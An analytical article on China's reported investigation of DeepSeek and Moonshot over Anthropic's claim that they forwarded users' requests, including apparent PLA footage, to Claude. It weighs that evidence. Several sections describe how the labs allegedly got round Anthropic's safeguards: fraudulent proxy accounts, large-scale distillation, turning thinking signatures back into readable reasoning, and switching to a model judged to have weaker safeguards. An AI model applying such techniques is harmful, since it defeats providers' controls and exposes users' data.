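China's best-known data penalty was close to the legal maximum of 5 percent of annual revenue. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion, which was about 4.6 percent of its 2021 revenue. It also fined Didi's two top executives 1 million yuan each. The regulator found 16 kinds of violation involving 64.7 billion items of personal information. Didi had taken screenshots from passengers' phones, collected more than 100 million items of facial recognition data, and stored drivers' ID numbers without encryption.

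Didi's case also had an American connection. The CAC opened its review two days after Didi listed in New York, when Chinese officials were worried that American authorities could get data from Chinese companies listed there. The CAC said Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security but refused to publish the details. It could likewise announce that Moonshot violated customers' privacy and keep anything about the PLA secret.

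But the published violations concerned how Didi collected and handled data in China, not its export of data. They went back seven years, and the CAC accused the company of deliberately evading supervision. The evidence against Moonshot covers three months of traffic, and the one forwarding episode that Anthropic counted lasted ten days. Both start-ups are also much smaller than Didi. At 5 percent of turnover, a fine of 8 billion yuan requires annual revenue of 160 billion yuan, far more than either earns.

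Two smaller cases may be better guides. In September 2023 the CAC fined the academic database CNKI 50 million yuan for mishandling personal information, also after a security review. Two years later Chinese police announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' information to Dior's headquarters in France without using an approved export route or obtaining separate consent. The authorities did not publish the amount. Dior's Shanghai company at least sent the data to its own parent company, whereas Moonshot allegedly sent data to a competitor through anonymous resellers.

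## What is known about China's investigation?

The CAC had opened a separate investigation of China's AI industry more than four months before Anthropic made its allegations about users' data. It began on 30 April 2026 and concerned data security and harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration announced investigation into AI application over data security*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The investigation covered companies that make large models as well as AI apps and services that create deepfakes or virtual people.

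On 6 July the CAC announced results from the first phase. Digital Policy Alert named five of the companies involved: Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax. All but Huawei also appear in the September report. Moonshot was not one of the five. No public evidence links this campaign to the later investigation, and it may have had little to do with data exports, since Digital Policy Alert classifies it as content moderation. But DeepSeek had evidently dealt with the CAC not long before that investigation. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was forwarding customers' requests to Claude in the month of the CAC's announcement.

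### One story and its retellings

On 22 September, twelve days after the September report, Jing Yang and Qianer Liu of The Information, citing unnamed "people with knowledge of the matter", reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over sensitive user data that may have reached Anthropic. The CAC had summoned all seven Chinese companies in Anthropic's report (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu) before concentrating on those two. Sputnik, which retold the story in Chinese the next morning, added that CAC officials had visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was.

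Other outlets picked up the story within hours. That day, Stan covered it for The Next Web, which had not verified it independently, and Dellinger (2026) covered it for the technology site Gizmodo in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*. A Ukrainian version, 24 Канал's *Китай почав розслідування проти DeepSeek і Moonshot AI*, and a French one, Rahmoune's (2026) *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*, followed on 23 September. 三村 (2026) published a careful Japanese summary, *中国がDeepSeek・Kimiのを調査か*, two days later.

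| Account | Date in September | Source it credits | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | 22 | People with knowledge of the matter | The original story |
| Stan | 22 | The Information and a post by Yang | Yang's reason for the choice of two companies |
| Dellinger | 22 | The Information | A guess about diplomacy |
| Sputnik | 23 | "Western tech media" | Office visits and fears about military, police and corporate data |
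| 24 Канал | 23 | Gizmodo, citing The Information | Nothing new about the investigation |
| ynet | 23 | None in its opening paragraph | Two questions for investigators: how the data reached Claude, and whether the transfer broke Chinese law |
| Rahmoune | 23 | None in its summary | Audits at other AI companies |
| 三村 | 25 | The Information | A check for official announcements |

These accounts all appear to rest on The Information's story, so they probably don't confirm it independently. Some of the details in the table probably come from that story too, with different outlets repeating different parts of it. None of the outlets cited an official or employee whom its own reporters had interviewed.

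The retellings also introduced mistakes. Dellinger mistook Anthropic's totals for all of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges for counts of users' requests. 24 Канал repeated this mistake and also wrote that the names and email addresses of hundreds of people had come from Chinese users who thought their data was staying in China, when those details most likely came from Xiaomi's users. Anyone relying on these two articles would think the CAC was investigating a leak of 35 million private questions.

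The original story is believable because many people would know about a summons to seven companies. The reporters could have found several sources, and any of the seven could have denied a false report. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly when Stan wrote, but their silence is only weak support for the story, because a company has little to gain by publicly discussing its regulator. The sources may also have had their own interests. An employee of Alibaba or Zhipu, for example, might have been glad to tell a reporter that the CAC had moved on to two rivals.

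The accounts of the summons and questioning are probably more reliable than those of the government's fears. Employees would know whether officials had come to the office and what they asked, but the sources could only infer why Beijing was worried unless some of them were officials.

### What the officials wanted to know

Sputnik called the interviews 约谈, the usual Chinese term for a meeting where a regulator questions or warns a company. Such a meeting is not a penalty, though it can come before one. Stan noted that the CAC licenses AI services for the Chinese market and can order companies to withdraw products without going to court first. Employees at Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore had good reason to take the questions seriously, even though the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

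According to Sputnik, the government feared that the two companies had exposed Chinese military, police and corporate data to the Americans and broken data security rules. Anthropic's report would not have helped officials much in judging the damage, because it did not name the users or the companies whose data had leaked.

The CAC would have had to rely on Moonshot's and DeepSeek's staff and records. The records, including network logs, could show which customers' requests went abroad if the companies recorded where each one was sent. This may be why officials went to the offices instead of only calling executives in. No account describes what the officials copied or took away.

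The scope of the investigation is also unclear. The CAC might be examining only the cases Anthropic described, or every request the two companies forwarded. It might also want to find the proxy services that carried the requests, or the customers who uploaded sensitive material. If the Chengdu file contained military data, the armed forces would probably have to be involved, but none of the news accounts mentions the military or the secrecy authorities taking part.

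According to the summary of Rahmoune's article, other AI companies, unnamed in the summary, had begun their own audits. If so, the news had worried companies beyond the two under investigation, which is understandable because the CAC had just summoned five others.

### Why DeepSeek and Moonshot, and not Alibaba?

Stan put the total traffic in Anthropic's report at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of it, and Moonshot and DeepSeek together for less than a fifth. Alibaba would therefore have been the obvious place for the CAC to start if it had wanted to stop distillation.

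Yang's explanation is that the examples in Anthropic's report drew the regulator to DeepSeek and Moonshot. This makes sense for an agency that enforces data law, because Anthropic did not describe any of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges as a customer's request. If Alibaba's engineers wrote them all, the traffic might reveal a good deal about the company's plans without exposing any customer's files.

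Stan's article says Anthropic accused all seven companies of relaying customers' requests, which makes the CAC's choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot look stranger than it was. Anthropic described live forwarding only at those two companies, so the CAC could have chosen them for that reason alone, without reading any of the examples.

Xiaomi's case helps distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic accused Xiaomi of sending users' conversations to Claude but published no example involving Chinese state data. If the CAC had been concerned about any transfer of user data, it would probably have focused on Xiaomi too, but no account suggests that it did. This fits Yang's explanation, because the report mentions Chinese soldiers, police and state companies under Moonshot and DeepSeek but not under Xiaomi.

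But Xiaomi's case differed in other ways, any of which could have made it a lower priority. Its traffic was much smaller and came earlier, and many of the conversations it allegedly replayed were probably from users outside China, whose data Chinese export rules barely cover. The CAC's choice is therefore consistent with Yang's explanation but does not show that the examples alone were decisive.

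MiniMax fits this explanation less well. It allegedly set up a proxy service in secret. If people in China use the service, it regularly sends Chinese data abroad, and Anthropic says it was built to keep a copy. A regulator worried about exports might have wanted to investigate that even without an example of what customers had sent. But the service openly sells access to American models, so its customers know that their requests are leaving China, while Kimi showed its users no such warning on the screen.

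If Yang is right, Anthropic's choice of which examples to publish helped determine which companies the CAC investigated. Those examples are an incomplete guide to China's data leaks, because Anthropic sees only what reaches Claude and published examples of users' data for just two companies. A Chinese company that forwarded its customers' requests only to OpenAI or Google would not have appeared in the September report. The CAC's focus on two companies also doesn't mean that it cleared the other five.

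### Denials in public and a visit to Washington

The Commerce Ministry issued a statement rejecting the American accusations on September 9, the day before Anthropic published its allegations about users' data. As 三村 pointed out, the statement therefore cannot be Beijing's answer to those allegations, or its official view of the investigation. Nor can the remarks Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made the same day as the statement. According to Sputnik, Mao also asked Washington to carry out what the two countries' presidents had agreed, and said that China and the United States should cooperate more on AI.

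Beijing would find it harder to maintain its denials if the CAC published its full findings. The CAC could not establish that Moonshot had sent customers' requests to Anthropic without confirming the American allegation that Moonshot was using Claude on a large scale. It could reduce the embarrassment by announcing a privacy violation and describing the recipient only as an overseas company.

三村 recalled that Taiwan's digital ministry moved in January 2025 to restrict the use of DeepSeek in government agencies and critical infrastructure because it was worried about cross-border data transfers and leaks. The Chinese government was now reportedly worried too, about where DeepSeek had sent its users' data.

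The Information's story appeared just before Xi Jinping's late-September visit to the United States, where he and Trump were expected to discuss AI. Dellinger thought the timing was probably no coincidence and suggested the investigation might be "a bit of an olive branch". 24 Канал repeated the idea, calling the investigation a possible gesture of goodwill.

Neither outlet offered evidence for this beyond the dates, which are weak support. The story came out on 22 September, but no published account gives the date the CAC began asking questions. Anthropic's report is enough to explain why a data regulator would act between 10 and 22 September, even without a presidential visit.

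The investigation also concerned data leaving China, whereas Washington had asked for action on distillation. If Beijing wanted credit for a concession, an official announcement would have been the simplest way to get it. Officials might have leaked the news instead, but nothing public identifies them as the source.

### No announcement and no known outcome

三村 looked for a CAC notice announcing the investigation and found none as of 24 September. There was also no public document confirming that state secrets had leaked, that either company had broken Chinese law, or that the CAC had decided on a penalty. The international press appears to have reported no outcome, official comment or company statement by 5 December 2026, though Beijing may have published a short notice in Chinese that went unnoticed abroad.

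Ten weeks without a decision would not be unusual. The CAC took just over a year to review and fine Didi, and about fifteen months to do the same with CNKI. At that pace, it would not reach a decision on Moonshot and DeepSeek before the autumn of 2027.

But the CAC announced those two reviews when it opened them. If it never turns its questioning of Moonshot and DeepSeek into a formal case, it could end the matter with a private warning and an order to stop forwarding data, and the public might not hear about either.

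## How strong is the evidence that the data was forwarded?

Almost everything public about the forwarding comes from Anthropic, which published no logs for outsiders to check. Its account of the Chengdu footage combines five claims, some much better supported than others. The grades below assume that Anthropic described its own records honestly.

| Claim | What it rests on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
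| The requests reached Claude | Anthropic's own servers received them | Very strong |
| Real users wrote them | The contents of the requests | Strong |
| Moonshot or DeepSeek sent them | Inference, mostly from evidence Anthropic did not publish | Fairly strong for Moonshot, weaker for DeepSeek |
| The users did not know | Inference from the companies' public terms and ordinary business sense | Likely |
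| The Chengdu user had ties to the PLA | A judgement that Anthropic did not explain | Plausible |

Most readers took from the headlines that Moonshot secretly sent the Chinese military's data to America. That story requires all five claims to be true. If the claims were independent and each were 85 percent likely (an arbitrary figure), the story would have only a 44 percent chance of being true. The CAC needs only the first three claims to be true, which would mean that Moonshot exported a customer's data, whoever the customer was.

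### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's servers received the text and files of each request, along with details of the account that sent it, and produced Claude's answer. Anthropic could not see Moonshot's servers or customers' screens, so it must have inferred that Moonshot displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's.

Anthropic could have had good grounds for that. A request usually includes the earlier part of the conversation, so the customer's second question would reach Anthropic along with Claude's first answer. If the customer had written "that didn't work", somebody had evidently read the answer. In a coding session, the next request would include the output of a command that Claude had written, showing that a computer had run it. Anthropic did not say whether it relied on such evidence.

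The contents of the five requests Anthropic described also make it likely that real people wrote them. An engineer inventing training exercises has no reason to include working passwords from several companies, or footage of one person from hundreds of cameras. But labs do simulate users, and Anthropic found Xiaomi using Claude to write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. Even if the published examples are genuine, some of Moonshot's almost 300,000 "customer requests" could be artificial or come from its own staff testing the product.

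Anthropic was also inconsistent about whether the requests were forwarded live. It wrote in its overview that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot "fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude", which sounds as if they sent the conversations afterwards. It wrote in its account of Moonshot that Claude had answered instead of Kimi. Both descriptions could fit a long conversation that Kimi began and Claude continued, or Moonshot could have used both methods. If Moonshot only sent the Chengdu request to Claude afterwards, the footage still left China, but the user never saw Claude's answer.

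### Could somebody else have made the switch?

The hardest part of the claim to prove is that Moonshot and DeepSeek did the forwarding themselves. In February Anthropic gave some reasons for each attribution, including metadata that matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September it said it had "high confidence" but gave no comparable reasons for Moonshot or DeepSeek. It explained only in general terms that it uses metadata and irregular activity to find proxy accounts, then tries to work out which organisation is behind them.

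Proxies make forwarded requests difficult to trace, because several labs can share the same accounts and automatic tools can remove identifying metadata. The content signals that Anthropic described in February, such as thousands of similar prompts, would not help much either, since real customers ask about many different things. Anthropic must have recognised the forwarding some other way.

Moonshot could be innocent if a Chinese developer sold an app that supposedly runs on Kimi but sent its users' questions to Claude through a transfer station because Claude's answers are better. Naming Kimi would also help the developer with Chinese officials, who expect public services to use a registered model. Users would think they were talking to Kimi, and Anthropic would see requests that mention Kimi coming from fraudulent accounts, all without Moonshot's knowledge. A reseller that offers many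 models could cause the same confusion if its software switched customers to Claude whenever Kimi was overloaded.

This is more plausible than it may seem, because a popular app could easily produce 30,000 requests a day. Dishonest resellers usually replace an expensive model with a cheap one, which makes it less likely. But a reseller with stolen accounts pays little for Claude, and it might want Claude's answers to sell the transcripts. SenseTime's purchases show that such transcripts have buyers.

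The best published evidence against the innocent explanation concerns Claude's thinking signatures. When Claude reasons before answering, Anthropic's API returns a signature, which is a coded reference to the reasoning, instead of the reasoning itself. The API can use the signature to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot saved signatures from the answers to forwarded requests, then used new sessions to get Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning for training.

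If so, the same signature would have passed through Anthropic's systems at least twice, once in Claude's answer to a customer and again when someone tried to extract the reasoning. Anthropic could have matched the two appearances. If it had separately traced the extraction to Moonshot's engineers, the match would link the customer's request to Moonshot. An app developer who only wanted better answers would have no use for old signatures.

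A reseller could have sold transcripts to Moonshot with the signatures still in them. In that case, Moonshot would have bought other people's data and would not be the source of the leak. Anthropic seems to have considered this, since it wrote that Moonshot "also" extracted reasoning from transcripts it had obtained "through other means". That wording implies that Anthropic could tell forwarded conversations from acquired ones, but Anthropic did not explain how or confirm that it had matched any signatures.

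The case against DeepSeek depends even more on unpublished evidence. DeepSeek allegedly tagged harness users inside its own systems, so Anthropic could not have observed the tagging from the requests alone. Perhaps Anthropic's investigators noticed that all the customer traffic came from harnesses and guessed that DeepSeek was tagging those users. In that case, an outside tool could explain the pattern almost as well, because programmers who use harnesses are the most likely to send their requests through routing services.

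Anthropic may instead have seen DeepSeek's code. Anthropic says that engineers at several of the accused labs used Claude for this kind of work, including at SenseTime to write a distillation pipeline and at Alibaba to build internal infrastructure for developing models. Anthropic also knew that Zhipu employees had switched to an older Claude model because they judged its safeguards weaker, and it probably learned their reasons by reading something they had written. If a DeepSeek engineer had asked Claude to fix the program that tagged users, Anthropic would have evidence close to a confession, but it has not said that this happened.

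An outside app or reseller is therefore unlikely to explain all of Moonshot's forwarded traffic, but it could more easily explain a single request. Anthropic could be right that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests in bulk and still have wrongly attributed the Chengdu request to Moonshot, particularly if some of the proxy's accounts also served other customers.

### The users' knowledge and the PLA

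It is reasonable to guess that Moonshot kept any forwarding secret, but Anthropic admitted that it did not know. Moonshot could disprove the guess by publishing a notice or contract clause that disclosed the forwarding, if it had one.

The claimed link to the PLA is the hardest claim for outsiders to evaluate because, unlike Anthropic, they have not read the request. "Likely affiliated" could describe a user whose request named their unit or one whose request only showed a pedestrian near a barracks. Without Anthropic's reasons, a military user is one possibility among several, though Anthropic's statement gives it some support.

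### An advisory about distillation

In an advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused both companies of using Claude on a large scale, but the advisory does not appear to support the forwarding claim. The title the NSA announced refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". SecureWorld's long summary lists proxy services, fraudulent accounts, extraction of reasoning and automatic switching between routes, but no case in which a company passed on its own customers' requests.

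The agencies' list of techniques includes central routing systems, which can send a request to any of several models and providers. A lab with such a system could forward a customer's question with little extra work. But it could also use the system only for exercises its engineers had written, and the agencies apparently did not suggest otherwise.

The agencies' evidence is not fully independent of Anthropic's either. They cited industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, and Anthropic had disclosed a network of that size in February. It also said then that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. The advisory's story about a lab that redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours closely resembles one that Anthropic told about MiniMax in February. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini,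 2026) attributed the redirection to Moonshot, but SecureWorld also named MiniMax. The agencies also made charges about OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, so Anthropic cannot have been their only source.

The government went further than Anthropic on one point. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies alleged that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data". Two days later Anthropic, which had the records, said the campaigns it had attributed were aimed at its Opus-class models, and it named only Opus in its account of Moonshot. Anthropic may have left out what it knew about Fable, or the agencies may have had other sources. Either way, the advisory and the September report describe somewhat different events, so they are not simply two accounts of the same ones.

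The agencies did not mention forwarding, but this is only weak evidence that it did not happen. They were writing for American AI developers who wanted to stop distillation, and the privacy of Kimi's customers was not their subject.

### Why "I'm Claude" proves little

Months before the September report, people had noticed Kimi calling itself Claude. AI Productivity's *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* described a shared conversation in which a user greeted Kimi and asked what it was, and Kimi answered "I'm Claude". It gave rerouting to Anthropic as one of two possible explanations. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) discussed the same behaviour in March.

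If Kimi says "I'm Claude", that is little help in telling whether the data was forwarded to Claude or Kimi was trained on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. A language model gives its name by producing the words that its training and instructions make likely, not by looking it up, so a model trained on many of Claude's answers may learn to write "I'm Claude". Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If that is true, Kimi might use the name even when it runs entirely on Moonshot's computers.

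Instructions can also make a model claim to be Claude. China-US Focus explained that Moonshot's API accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so a customer can use a tool built for Claude with Kimi by changing one address. If the tool's built-in instructions address the model as Claude, Kimi may identify itself as Claude. China-US Focus got part of this explanation by asking Claude, which has no special knowledge of Moonshot's servers. According to SecureWorld, MiniMax tried the reverse, using instructions that told Claude Code it was a MiniMax product.

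Other models have also misnamed themselves, including DeepSeek's R1, which sometimes called itself ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Productivity. Both companies publish models that can be downloaded and tested offline. If an offline copy calls itself Claude, it can't be forwarding data, so it must have picked up the name from its training or its instructions.

A company that wanted to hide forwarding would also tell Claude to call itself Kimi, or replace the name before the customer saw it, so a Kimi that always gives its own name does not prove that no data was forwarded. Even if the name were a reliable sign, the March episode could not confirm the September allegation, because it predates the May to July period for which Anthropic counted Moonshot's traffic.

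### How to test which model is answering

Researchers have better methods than asking a model its name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared an online service with a trusted copy of the model it claimed to offer. They sent each prompt to both several times and measured how similar the two sets of answers were. A model's output is partly random, so individual answers will differ, but over many prompts the same model should produce the same spread of answers. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the service is probably running something else.

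With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a changed model about 77 percent of the time. The researchers then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. A company can change a model's answers by compressing it to save money, so failing the test doesn't prove fraud.

The method works best when a company replaces a model for everyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that text-only tests are less effective when the replacement is subtle or applies only to a random subset of requests. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are more revealing, but many services do not show them.

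Moonshot's alleged forwarding would have been hard to catch. If it forwarded one request in a hundred, a tester who sent 100 prompts would have a 37 percent chance of getting no answer from Claude, and would need 299 prompts for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. The tester would then have to recognise that answer among hundreds from Moonshot's own model. Catching DeepSeek would have been harder still, because it allegedly forwarded only requests from selected users of coding harnesses. A tester who used its chat window, or its API without a harness, would have seen nothing unusual no matter how many prompts they sent.

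A tester also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Moonshot had not yet released K3 for download in the days after its launch, but earlier Kimi models and DeepSeek's models were available. None of the coverage of Anthropic's allegations mentions such a test on Kimi or DeepSeek during the summer of 2026. A new test would show only what the services do now, and both companies have had good reason since September to stop any forwarding.

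林承志 wrote that only a service's architecture and processing records can confirm where its answers come from. This is right for occasional forwarding that ended months ago, but slightly overstated as a general rule, because large and steady substitution leaves statistical traces that outsiders can measure.

### A competitor's word

Anthropic has several reasons to want people to believe this allegation. Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's best public model in tests at less than a third of the price. Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, and it argued in February that people wrongly take the Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that the limits do not work. If some of Kimi's good answers came from Claude, those answers would not be proof of Chinese progress. China-US Focus recounted that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the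 military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A story in which Anthropic caught Chinese labs mishandling military data was therefore useful to it in Washington.

Anthropic's own record drew mockery when it first accused the Chinese labs in February. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a notably sceptical reaction, with commentators bringing up the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors over pirated books and a separate case about data taken from Reddit. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the company improves its own models through distillation, 林承志 reported. None of this bears on whether Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests, since a company can treat authors badly and still report its server logs correctly.

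One reason to believe Anthropic is that its accusation was specific. It named the companies and gave the number of requests, the number of accounts and the length of the period. Moonshot's staff would know at once if these figures were invented, and so would any Chinese regulator who checked the company's records. Beijing had just spent the summer calling American accusations baseless and would have welcomed proof that one was made up, so vaguer charges would have been safer if Anthropic had only wanted to smear a rival.

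Anthropic also published details that weakened its story. It admitted it did not know whether Moonshot had notified customers. It wrote that it had no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data, though suggesting otherwise would have caused more alarm in Washington. And by describing the five requests, it revealed that it had read Chinese users' files, which is awkward for a company that sells businesses a confidential service.

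I think Anthropic's interests matter most where it had to use judgement. They give little reason to doubt that it received the requests, because inventing 300,000 of them would be reckless. They give more reason for caution about which five examples it chose, how firmly it linked one user to the PLA, and whether it tried hard enough to rule out an app or reseller before blaming Moonshot.

### What the investigation and the silence add

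The reported CAC investigation shows that Chinese officials took the allegation seriously, but not that they found it true. The CAC would probably have summoned the companies even if it expected the allegation to prove false, because a regulator has to ask questions when it hears that military footage may have reached an American company.

The CAC's decision to concentrate on DeepSeek and Moonshot would be stronger evidence if it had followed an inspection of all seven companies' records. But if Anthropic's examples drew the regulator to those two, as Yang wrote, the choice is not new evidence of what happened. The CAC could confirm or refute the forwarding by publishing its findings, and the two companies could do so by releasing their logs, but none of the three is known to have done this.

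If the CAC had quickly found that no customer's request went abroad, Beijing would have had a good reason to announce it. It had not done so by early December, which favours Anthropic a little. But China has not publicly acknowledged the investigation, and officials might not want to draw attention to it even to clear the companies.

Neither company had commented publicly when Stan wrote about the investigation on 22 September. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* reported that representatives of all six companies accused in the American advisory, including these two, did not immediately respond, and that the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry.

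Moonshot's people said more in July, when the dispute was about Fable. The forwarding allegation was more damaging because it concerned customers' secrets, and an innocent company would normally want to reassure its customers quickly. But a denial that the CAC later contradicted would be worse than silence. The two companies' silence is therefore only slight evidence against them. Even one page of their logs would be much stronger evidence for or against the allegation.
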